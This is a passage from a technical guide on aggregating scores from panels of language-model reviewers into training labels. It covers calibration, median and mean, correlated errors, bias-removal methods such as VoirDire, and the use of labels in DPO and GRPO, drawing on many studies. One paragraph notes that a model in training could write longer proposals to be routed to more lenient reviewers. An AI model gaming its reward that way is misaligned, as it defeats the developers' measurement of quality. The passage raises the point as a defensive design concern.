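| As reliable as the others, but in reverse | 0.71 |

Including a reviewer like B in an average therefore does no harm but adds nothing, while including one like C makes the average worse. With enough trusted scores, a developer could give a negative weight to a reviewer like C, whose scores are reversed. This is risky unless the developer knows why they are reversed. If a reviewer gives long answers higher scores and the weak probe items happen to be long, its scores will be reversed on the probes but perhaps not on the training data.

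Li's results without calibration also support removing reviewers. On JudgeBench, the top five reviewers picked the better answer 79.3 percent of the time, against 73.9 percent for the full panel. On RewardBench, the top five did so 95.9 percent of the time, against 93.6 percent for the full panel.

The multilingual comparison by Mikhailov and colleagues shows the same pattern for simple majority votes:

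| Reviewers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 45.7 |
| The nine with the most readable verdicts | 46.5 |
| The five with the highest macro-F1 | 48.9 |
| The best single reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 |

Removing weak reviewers helped, but no panel beat Gemini, the best single reviewer. The gap between Gemini and the panel of the top five is small, and the researchers appear to have picked the five using the same data they tested the panel on, which favours that panel. To use a single reviewer, a developer would have to know in advance which one was best. Gemini led in six of the seven languages and Qwen3 32B in the seventh.

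The vote gained so little because the models shared errors. The top five agreed with one another more than with people, with an average kappa of 0.46 against 0.28. On 8.9 percent of the verdicts, all five agreed with one another but not with the human annotator, most often because they preferred one answer where the person saw a tie. Choosing models from different families would not necessarily have helped, because models from the same family agreed about as much as models from different families, apart from two closely related versions of Llama. Measuring how often reviewers make the same mistakes is therefore better than assuming that models from different developers make different ones.

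### When the minority may be right

Removing the reviewers that disagree most with human experts can also remove a legitimate opinion. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

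The examiners and the models agreed well on ten of the answers. The other five answered a question about company law, for which the grading rules did not cover candidates who reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Three of the five answers omitted that citation. Two examiners treated these three as good answers and gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third considered the reasoning unusable and gave them 1 or 2.

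Of the 26 models, 22 scored these answers at or near the majority's level, and three scored them between the majority and the third examiner. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to the third examiner, and its scores were not consistently within that examiner's range. Larger and more expensive models were no more likely to score like the third examiner.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of selecting reviewers would have filtered out the minority view. Suppose three examiners give an answer 7, 7 and 1.5, for an average of 5.2. A reviewer that gives it 7 misses the average by 1.8 points, and one that gives it 1.5 misses by 3.7. A developer who keeps the reviewers closest to the average will keep the first and drop the second, although each matches at least one qualified examiner. The remaining reviewers will then agree closely with one another, which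 looks like reliability. In the study, agreement among three leading models was 0.77, compared with 0.36 among the examiners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The evidence is limited to a disagreement over three answers to one question and a single examiner. The study does not show that the minority was right or how often such gaps occur. It does suggest looking at items on which the experts split before using those items to remove a reviewer. If the rubric doesn't cover the point, the developer can decide on a rule, add it to the rubric and rerun all the reviewers. If both readings are acceptable, those items shouldn't count for or against a reviewer.

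### Choosing reviewers item by item

A fixed panel uses the same reviewers for everything, even though a reviewer may be good at short answers and bad at long ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, developed a method called Jury-on-Demand that picks a different panel for each item. It works in four steps:

1. Ten models score items that people have already scored.
2. For each model and criterion, a small program learns to predict when the model's score will be close to the human one. It uses features of the text such as length, complexity and topic.
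3. For each new item, the method selects the models with the highest predicted reliability.
4. It averages their scores, giving more weight to the models it expects to be more reliable.

The researchers tested Jury-on-Demand on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. When judging whether the documents supported an answer, Jury-on-Demand scored 0.68, compared with 0.65 for a fixed set of fitted weights, 0.63 for the best single model and 0.58 for the average of all ten models.

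Removing the weaker models permanently did not help in the results for completeness, which the researchers report separately for three data sets:

| Data set | All ten models | Fixed panel of the best models | Jury-on-Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| ASQA | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| QASPER | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The fixed panel never beat the average of all ten reviewers. Results typically varied by 0.03 to 0.09 between runs, so the gain from Jury-on-Demand on QASPER may be due to chance, but the gain on ASQA is too large to be explained that way.

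Gemini 2.0 Flash is an example of why choosing reviewers for each item can help. It was about as good as the other models at checking short answers, but it gave full marks to too many long answers that the documents did not support. Jury-on-Demand rarely selected it for long answers. Removing it permanently would have lost its useful scores on short answers, and keeping it for every item would have added its errors on long ones.

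The method needs many human scores. Li and colleagues used 80 percent of their human-scored items to train and tune it, and the training carried over only partly to new subject areas. A developer with a few hundred trusted scores would probably do better with a fixed panel and, at most, a simple exception such as leaving one reviewer out for long items.

Choosing reviewers by item also makes differences in severity a problem again, because different reviewers score different items. The developer therefore has to put the reviewers' scores on a common scale first. The researchers tried correcting for models that scored consistently high or low, which sometimes improved agreement with people and sometimes made it worse.

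Training adds another risk, which the study did not test. The model being trained controls the features that decide who scores an item, such as its length. If long proposals go to more lenient reviewers, the model can earn higher rewards by writing longer ones. With a fixed panel, it can't change who scores its work.

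## Combining the remaining scores into one label

The invented panel now consists of A, D and E. If all three score every proposal, the developer can average their scores. Differences in severity become a problem when scores are missing. Suppose only D scored Strong 3, giving it a 4, and only A scored Weak 3, giving it a 5. The weak proposal then ranks above the strong one on raw scores.

### Standardising each reviewer's scores

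Standardising, the rescaling described earlier, subtracts each reviewer's mean and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j}{\text{SD}_j}$$

Across the six original proposals, D's scores had a mean of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so D's 4 becomes 0.71. A's scores had a mean of 6.00 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so A's 5 becomes −0.46, which puts the strong proposal ahead again.

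Standardising also gives the reviewers equal influence. E's scores are more spread out than D's, so they affect a plain average more, even though D separated strong proposals from weak ones at least as well.

The method assumes that the reviewers scored comparable items. If A had scored only the three strong proposals and D only the three weak ones, A's 7 for Strong 3 would become −1.22 and D's 2 for Weak 1 would become +0.71. Standardising would have removed the real difference between the strong and weak proposals. To prevent this, the developer can assign items to reviewers at random, or have every reviewer score one common set and calculate each reviewer's mean and standard deviation from those scores.

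Screening has to come first. Standardising turns Reviewer B's single 7 into −2.24, as shown earlier, so keeping B would have changed the order of the weak proposals:

| Proposal (invented) | Average standardised score, A, D and E | With B included |
|---|---|---|
| Weak 1 | −0.92 | −0.57 |
| Weak 2 | −1.17 | −0.77 |
| Weak 3 | −0.76 | −1.13 |

Weak 3 drops from the best of the three to the worst because B gave it one point less than the others.

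A standardised score describes an item only relative to its batch. If the next batch is better, a label of 0 will stand for better work than before. Fixed cutoffs and comparisons between batches therefore need anchor items.

### Calibrating with anchor items

In anchor calibration, the developer compares each reviewer's scores for the anchors with the anchors' trusted scores and uses the differences to adjust the reviewer's other scores. The simplest adjustment is a mean offset. If reviewer D scores the anchors 2.5 points too low on average, the developer adds 2.5 to all of D's scores.

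Sunkavalli tested several adjustments on the Portuguese essays. Each of 200 random splits used the anchor essays to set the adjustments and 400 other essays to test them.

| Adjustment | Anchors | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

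The errors are root-mean-square errors of individual reviewers, averaged over the twelve models. Ten anchors were enough for most of the improvement that a mean offset can give. The difference between the mean offset and linear equating was too small to distinguish from chance.

Linear equating normally stretches or shrinks a reviewer's scores until their mean and standard deviation match the human ones. Equipercentile mapping goes further and matches the whole distribution, so that a score at the reviewer's 90th percentile becomes the human score at the 90th percentile. Sunkavalli attributes its weak result to overfitting, but there is a simpler explanation. The human scores had a standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of about 180 points, and the reviewers' average correlation $r$ with them was about 0.52. Once the means and spreads match, the typical error is

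$$\sigma_h\sqrt{2(1-r)} \approx 176$$

whereas the straight line that minimises squared error gives

$$\sigma_h\sqrt{1-r^2} \approx 154$$

These values are very close to the reported 178 and 154, so the "linear equating" in the study looks like a least-squares line. The equipercentile method probably did worse because matching the human spread also keeps the reviewer's errors large. A least-squares line pulls uncertain scores towards the middle. With a correlation of 0.52, the adjusted scores have only 52 percent of the human spread. The least-squares line is the better choice when the label should match the human score as closely as possible, but few items will then reach a high cutoff.

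Calibration does not correct a reviewer's mistakes about particular items. At the pass mark of 600, adjusting Nova Lite's scores by a mean offset calculated from 100 anchors cut the share of essays it wrongly failed from 56 to 10 percent. But it then wrongly passed 16 percent, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

The anchors also have to resemble the items that need labels. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models score 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already scored each speech. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, mostly to machine-written speeches. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the human-written speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. An offset computed from human-written anchors would have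 been about zero, so it would not have corrected the GPT-2 scores. For training labels, the anchors should therefore come from the model that the developer plans to train.

A developer can reuse the anchors to detect changes in a reviewer. Switching the reviewer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the essay scores by 133 points. Rescoring 20 anchor essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied. Calibrating each Sonnet version on 100 anchors reduced the false decline to nearly zero.

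### Mean or median

A median is unaffected by how far an extreme score lies from the others. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median of three reviewers so that one unusually strict or lenient reviewer cannot determine the score. If a reviewer comes from the same company as the model being tested, the benchmark leaves that reviewer out and averages the other two. On the two parts of the rubric that needed the most professional judgement, switching to the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05, though this does not show which method was more accurate.

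Taking the median before correcting for severity can leave a reviewer with no influence on the label. D gave the lowest score of the three to every invented proposal, so the median of the raw scores is always the lower of A's and E's scores, and D's opinion about which proposals are better never affects it.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, analyse what happens when a reviewer sometimes fails completely. If reviewer $j$ fails on a share $\alpha_j$ of calls and its failed scores average $\mu_j$, the mean of $N$ otherwise unbiased reviewers has a bias of

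$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\,(\mu_j - q)$$

where $q$ is the item's quality. Suppose three reviewers score an item with a quality of 8 and one of them returns a 0 on 10 percent of calls. The average bias is only −0.27, but when the failure occurs the label is 2.7 points too low. A median of 8, 8 and 0 is still 8.

Acharya and colleagues prove that reviewer failures can bias the mean without limit, but only if scores can be arbitrarily large. On a scale from 1 to 10, one failed reviewer out of three can move the mean by at most 3 points. The most common natural failure in their study was an unreadable answer, which their program recorded as a zero. A developer can avoid this problem by treating the score as missing. Across 13 downloadable models, an average of 0.6 percent of answers were unreadable on one data set and 3.4 percent on another.

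For items with several criterion scores, they recommend the geometric median. It treats each reviewer's scores as a point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_z \sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert z - y_j \rVert$$

The geometric median treats each reviewer's scores together, so it can detect an odd combination even when each score is plausible alone. With only one score per reviewer, it is the ordinary median. When the researchers replaced some reviewers' scores with random mixtures of the lowest and highest possible values, the geometric median had about 19 percent less error than the mean.

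When no reviewer fails, the median is less precise than the mean. With three reviewers whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the median's variance is about 35 percent higher. The mean is therefore the better default after screening and calibration. A developer can also compute both and inspect the items on which they differ widely.

### How much correlated errors reduce the benefit

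Suppose each of $k$ reviewers has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right]$$

The average of $n$ independent reviewers would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the *effective number of reviewers*:

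$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

As the panel grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$.

| Reviewers | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.39$ | $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The middle column uses the correlation from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026. In that study, nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives the 2.18 independent reviewers mentioned earlier. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model, Qwen3 32B. A simulation with the same individual error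 rates but independent votes predicted about 94 percent.

On two similar tasks, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying that model required the correct labels. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent reviewers.

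Using models from different companies did not eliminate the correlation between them. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) found a stronger family effect in *SynthAVE*. They paired each of seven model families with three prompts to make 21 reviewers, which checked whether product descriptions supported 12,726 stated facts, such as a product's colour. The correlation between reviewers' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 reviewers gave about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. A panel of three reviewers from different families, all using the same prompt, was 91.8 percent accurate, against 89.9 percent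 for three reviewers from one family using different prompts.

This panel did beat its best member, by about 95 to 92 percent, despite having nearly the same effective number as the panel of nine. But the comparison favours the panel, because the researchers accepted the original label without human review whenever the panel agreed with it. This happened for 89 percent of the items, and the panel was counted as right on all of them. The effective number also doesn't determine whether a panel beats its best member, because it doesn't measure how much better that member is than the rest.

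The result depends on what the panel is supposed to estimate, too. In the 32-reviewer study introduced earlier, Li and colleagues used the same three language tasks and measured the panel in three ways:

| What the comparison measures | Worth of 32 reviewers |
|---|---|
| Correlation between right-or-wrong errors | 1.97–2.23 independent votes |
| Error in estimating how people's labels divide | 2.30–3.75 people |
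| Variety in the reviewers' deviations from people's labels | 4.24–6.50 people |

For the second measure, the researchers compared the models' votes on each item with the labels of 100 people. If 60 people chose one label and 40 another, a perfect panel would split the same way. The 32 models estimated these splits about as accurately as two to four randomly chosen people would. Adding any number of models with similar errors would raise the three values only to between 2.4 and 4.0 people.

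The third measure is higher because reviewers can differ in many ways and still share a large error. A developer who wants accurate labels should therefore rely on the error of the combined result and use variety to find useful reviewers.

### What changes with numerical scores

These studies all concern votes or categories. The formula for $k_{\text{eff}}$ fits averaged numerical scores better, because it describes the variance of an average exactly, while the accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how often each reviewer is right. However, $\rho$ may be quite different for numerical scores, because they can share small errors that would never change a vote.

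Acharya and colleagues consider correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 typical of varied panels that give numerical scores, and they recommend panels of three. That is sensible for saving money, but adding more reviewers still helps. At a correlation of 0.3, going from three to nine raises the effective number of reviewers from 1.9 to 2.6. Small models' errors can be much more correlated. In the two-model panel that Liu and colleagues expanded, the correlation was 0.80, and at that level no panel, however large, can exceed 1.25 effective reviewers.

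To measure $\rho$ for scores, the developer calibrates each reviewer, subtracts the trusted score from each anchor's calibrated score, and correlates these differences between reviewers. Calibrating first removes shared error that is easy to correct. For example, if every reviewer compresses the scale, they all score excellent work too low, which looks like correlated error until the developer stretches the scores back.

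Errors in the trusted scores have the opposite effect to random noise in the reviewers, because they raise the measured correlation. The same human score goes into every difference, so a mistake in it appears to be a mistake by every reviewer. If the reviewers' true errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$ and the human scores have an error variance of $\tau^2$, the measured correlation is

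$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

With equal variances, completely independent reviewers seem to have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging several people's scores for each anchor reduces this false correlation.

Like any figure based on correlations, the effective number also leaves out severity.

### Weighting the reviewers

If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives each reviewer a weight proportional to one over its error variance. For three reviewers with error variances of 1, 1 and 2, the best weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The variance of the average is then 0.40, compared with 0.44 for equal weights. The gain is small because the reviewers have similar error variances, as they usually do after screening.

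Correlated errors make the best weights harder to estimate. If two reviewers have typical errors of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the second reviewer gets a negative weight whenever $\rho > \sigma_1/\sigma_2$. For typical errors of 1 and 1.5, the threshold is about 0.67. A small mistake in estimating the correlation can therefore change the sign of a weight.

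In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, weighting votes by each reviewer's measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each reviewer's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without correct labels, lowered accuracy to 70.7 percent. Weights based on the correlations between reviewers helped on one data set and hurt on another.

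For numerical scores, *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared several ways of predicting human ratings of news summaries. The best single reviewer had a mean squared error of 0.0450 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a panel of all seven without selection had 0.0601. The best method that used all seven outputs reached 0.0446, almost no better than the single reviewer, and it needed seven times as many calls. The unselected panel may have done badly partly because the researchers calibrated panels by learning an average rating for each exact combination of outputs, and seven reviewers produce many combinations that rarely occur.

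Zhu and colleagues value a reviewer by how much it lowers the current panel's error, not by its accuracy alone, so an accurate reviewer that repeats another's mistakes adds little. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they started with the most accurate five or seven of their 32 models and replaced at most two. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the measure of variety by 25 to 56 percent. The removed models had ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. Searching through many panels favours those that score well by chance, so a developer should confirm such a gain on items not used in the search.

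With fewer than a few hundred anchors, equal weights are the safest choice. With more, the developer can fit weights on one part of the anchors and keep them only if they reduce the error on the rest.

### Separating quality from shared bias

Neither equal nor accuracy-based weighting removes a preference that all the reviewers share, such as one for longer text. The proof by Shin and Sala described earlier shows that removing it requires either an assumption or evidence beyond the reviewers' agreement.

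CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, relies on an assumption. For numerical scores, it works as follows:

1. Estimate how each pair of reviewers is related after accounting for all the others.
2. Split these relationships into a few direct links between particular reviewers and a small number of hidden factors that affect many reviewers at once.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as biases.
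4. Weight the reviewers by how strongly they respond to the quality factor.

Shin and Sala published VoirDire in November 2026, naming it after the questioning of potential jurors before a trial. Its evidence comes from an experiment.

1. **Change the surface.** The developer lists features that should not affect the score, such as length or formatting. A program or language model changes one feature in a sample of items, and automatic checks discard rewrites that seem to change the content. The main experiments used 32 pairs of original and rewritten items for each type of change.
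2. **Measure the movement.** The same reviewers score both versions. For each pair, the differences form a list $\Delta$ with one number per reviewer.
3. **Find the sensitive directions.** Averaging the products of these differences over all $M$ pairs gives a table, $G = \frac{1}{M}\sum \Delta\Delta^\top$, that records which reviewers move together and by how much.
4. **Reduce those movements.** For the reviewers' scores $x$ on an item, the method computes $\tilde{x} = x - \alpha Gx/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$. The setting $\alpha$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes the most sensitive direction completely.
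5. **Choose the weights.** The weights $w$ maximise

$$\frac{\text{Var}(w^\top\tilde{x})}{w^\top G w + \rho_0 \lVert w \rVert^2}$$

The numerator rewards labels that differ between items, and the denominator penalises labels that change when only an item's surface changes. The term $\rho_0$ keeps the weights from becoming extreme. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the label is $w^\top\tilde{x}$.

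In an invented example, padding a proposal raises A's score by 2 points, D's by 0 and E's by 1, so the plain average rises by 1. With $\alpha = 1$, step 4 removes this change entirely, but it also removes part of any real improvement that changes the scores in a similar way. If better work raises all three scores by 1 point, the adjusted scores change by −0.2, 1 and 0.4, and their average rises by only 0.4. Step 5 can recover some of the lost signal by giving D more weight.

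VoirDire depends on the reviewers reacting differently to the surface feature. If padding raised all three scores in the example equally, it would look just like an improvement in quality. No set of weights that adds up to 1 could remove its effect, and any other weights that removed it would also remove the effect of quality. When the reviewers all react alike, the developer could instead use the rewritten pairs to estimate the effect of length and subtract it from each label according to the item's length.

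Shin and Sala tested panels of 11 small models on six sets of items with numerical human scores. The table gives the average absolute error:

| Items (scale) | Plain average | CARE | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (1–5) | 1.089 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| News summaries (1–5) | 0.753 | 0.729 | 0.701 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (1–7) | 1.453 | 1.392 | 1.346 |
| Chatbot answers (0–4) | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
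| Simplified sentences (0–100) | 33.7 | 27.6 | 26.9 |
| Research papers (1–10) | 2.483 | 1.957 | 1.862 |

VoirDire had the lowest error on all six sets. Its error was 26.8 percent below that of the best alternative on Yelp reviews, but the reduction averaged only 3.5 percent on the other five. It was also the most accurate on five of six further sets with two possible answers. CARE did slightly better on the sixth, a set of comments rated for toxicity.

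The researchers tested for bias directly by having the panel score answers before and after someone else rewrote them with rich formatting. The plain average moved by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale. CARE's result moved by 0.42 and VoirDire's by 0.30, so both reduced the shared bias but did not remove it.

VoirDire also needs human labels. Making the rewritten pairs does not require any, but the researchers used labelled validation items to choose which surface changes to include and to set $\alpha$ and $\rho_0$. They set aside 10 percent of each numerical data set for validation, such as about 500 of the 5,000 Yelp reviews, and chose four types of change from 30 candidates. They chose one configuration using five overlapping random splits, so some validation items in one split were test items in another, which may have slightly inflated the results.

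The plain average in the table was not calibrated. A developer with 500 labelled items could have corrected its severity first, which might have narrowed the gap. The fair comparison for a new project is between VoirDire and an average calibrated on the same labels.

The rewrites must leave quality unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. For example, cutting repetition from a proposal may make it clearer as well as shorter. If clarity is one of the criteria, the method would treat a deserved rise in the score as bias. Experts can check a sample of the pairs for changes in quality.

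### Keeping the disagreement

An item scored 6, 6 and 6 has the same average as one scored 3, 6 and 9, but the second item's label is much more uncertain. The developer should therefore keep the original scores and store the variance of the calibrated scores and the number of valid scores beside each label. A training method can later give uncertain labels less influence.

For the invented panel, averaging the standardised scores gives these labels:

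| Proposal (invented) | Label | Variance between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong 1 | 1.35 | 0.01 |
| Strong 2 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Strong 3 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Weak 1 | −0.92 | 0.04 |
| Weak 2 | −1.17 | 0.15 |
| Weak 3 | −0.76 | 0.11 |

Weak 2 is the most contested because A and D scored it much lower relative to their own averages than E did. The variance of the raw scores would mostly have reflected D's tendency to score low.

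A variance from three scores is itself a rough estimate. It also understates the uncertainty of the label, because an error that moves all the reviewers together creates no disagreement. In the model with equally correlated errors, the variance between reviewers is on average $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and dividing it by $k$ gives the usual estimate of the label's error variance. The true error variance is larger by a factor of

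$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{1-\rho}$$

For three reviewers and a correlation of 0.39, this factor is 2.9, so the label's typical error is about 1.7 times the error estimated from the reviewers' disagreement. For nine reviewers with the same correlation, the typical error is about 2.6 times the estimate.

Disagreement is still a good guide to which items need human attention. In the Amazon study, the panel's accuracy fell steadily as agreement fell:

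| Share of reviewers that chose the winning answer | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Over 85% | 98.8% |
| 70–85% | 91.1% |
| 50–70% | 79.5% |
| Under 50% | 65.1% |

The first figure is partly circular, because the researchers accepted most of those labels for agreeing with the panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, people supplied all the correct labels, and the panel was right on 90.9 percent of unanimous items and 63.1 percent of the rest. Nine independent reviewers with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

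Scarinci and colleagues sent an expert the 1,416 items on which the panel contradicted the original label. They also had an expert check 400 of the items on which the two agreed. The expert rejected 12 of these 400 labels but none of the 100 on which the panel had been unanimous, though a sample of 100 could contain no errors even if the true error rate were as high as about 3 percent. The researchers estimated from these checks that 97.9 percent of the final labels were correct.

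A developer with numerical scores can do the same by sending people the items whose scores have the highest variance, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to find mistakes the whole panel shares, because items with shared mistakes have low variance and would otherwise never reach a person.

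## Training on the labels

Every item now has a label, the variance of the reviewers' scores and the number of valid scores. A developer can train a smaller model to predict the labels, turn differences between labels into preference pairs, or use the labels directly as rewards.

### Predicting the label

Calling a whole panel for millions of items is expensive. The developer can instead have the panel score a sample and train a smaller model to predict the labels of the rest. That model can serve as a reward model or as a filter that decides which items to keep. A suitable loss is the weighted squared error:

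$$L = \sum_i w_i\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{c + v_i/m_i}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the predicted score of item $i$, $y_i$ is its label, $v_i$ is the variance between reviewers and $m_i$ is the number of valid scores. The constant $c$ stands for error that does not show up as disagreement between reviewers, such as error they all share. To estimate $c$, the developer can take the average squared difference between the labels and the trusted scores of the anchor items, then subtract the average of $v_i/m_i$.

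The constant $c$ matters because a variance from three scores is a rough estimate. In the invented panel, Strong 1 has a variance of 0.01 and Weak 2 has a variance of 0.15. Strong 1 would count 15 times as much in training as Weak 2 with $c = 0$, but about 1.5 times as much with $c = 0.1$. If reviewers disagree most about unconventional proposals, though, weighting means the model learns least about those.

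A filter also needs a different cutoff from the one used on the labels, because predictions fitted by squared error vary less than the labels. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the labels and both follow bell curves, only about 3 percent of the predictions will reach a cutoff that 10 percent of the labels reach. It is simpler to choose what share of the items to keep and take those with the highest predictions.

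Squared error can also train a reviewer that writes its score as text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small models to reproduce a larger model's scores from 0 to 9. In the last stage, a predicted score $\hat{s}$ received a reward of $1 - (\hat{s} - s)^2/81$, where $s$ is the larger model's score, and an unusable answer received −1. An error of one point reduced the reward by about 0.01, and an error of five points reduced it by about 0.31. Most of the benefit of this stage came from better formatting. The share of badly formatted answers fell from 5–10 percent to less than 1 percent.

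The panel comparisons for SynthAVE, Amazon's set of product facts, measured how accurate the labels were. To find out whether a panel's labels also produce a better model, a developer can train one model on them and another on the best single reviewer's labels, then have people compare the two models' outputs without knowing which model produced which.

### Turning score gaps into preference pairs

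Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, without a separate reward model. The answer with the higher label becomes the preferred one, $y^+$, and the other becomes the rejected one, $y^-$. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, give a loss for each pair that is equivalent to

$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(d^+ - d^-)}\right), \qquad d = \ln\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

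Here $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $p_{\text{before}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The symbols $d^+$ and $d^-$ are the values of $d$ for the preferred and rejected answers. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the frozen copy. The loss starts at 0.69, when the two models are identical, and falls as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

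This loss treats a pair with a gap of 0.1 between its labels exactly like a pair with a gap of 3, so the developer should set a minimum gap. Suppose each label has an independent, normally distributed error of typical size $e$. If all true differences are equally likely beforehand, a gap of $g$ points the right way with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,e}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap equal to the typical error is right 76 percent of the time, and a gap twice as large 92 percent. The true figures are somewhat lower when the answers to a prompt are close in quality, as they often are.

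Suppose the six invented proposals all answered the same prompt. They form 15 pairs, and requiring a score gap of at least 0.5 keeps 11 of them. Nine of those 11 contrast a strong proposal with a weak one, so the model learns little about what makes a good proposal excellent. A very large gap can also be misleading. If the developer generates 50 answers and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest, the panel is more likely to have misjudged those two than a typical answer.

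Oh and colleagues compared choosing pairs at random with a method that picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest margin according to the model's own probabilities. The method raised the win rate no more than random choice did, and each round took about 20 times as long. The margin did not come from reviewers' scores, so the result is not evidence against requiring a minimum gap in those scores.

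In the same experiments, Oh and colleagues used a weak reward model to choose the preferred answers. The trained models often won more than 90 percent of comparisons with their starting versions, as judged by that reward model, but some lost more than 10 points of accuracy on general benchmarks. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less prone to this loss. Even so, a developer should track general ability as well as the win rate.

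### Using the label as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the panel or a reward model trained on its labels scores new answers throughout training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each reward $R_g$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{SD}(R)}$$

The result is the answer's *advantage*. Leaving out the limits that GRPO puts on each step, the update moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

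$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} A_g \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_g \mid x)$$

This makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a developer skips the screening and uses Reviewer B, which gives almost everything an 8, as the only source of rewards. If four answers to a prompt all get an 8, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The model learns nothing from that prompt, even if one answer was much better than the others.

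If B scores four answers 8, 8, 8 and 7, the mean is 7.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantages are 0.58 for each of the first three answers and −1.73 for the last. Scores of 9, 9, 9 and 2 would produce the same advantages. A one-point difference that might disappear if B scored the answers again therefore affects training as much as a seven-point difference would.

Averaging over a panel does not prevent this. Suppose three reviewers give each of four answers an 8, except that one reviewer gives the last answer a 7. The labels are then 8, 8, 8 and 7.67, and the advantages are again 0.58 and −1.73. Averaging shrinks the difference, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it again. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, proves that this scaling can amplify one vote by a factor equal to the number of voters. One model's training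 broke down under such scaling, but another trained well once the researchers controlled the length of its outputs, so they describe the result as a worst case.

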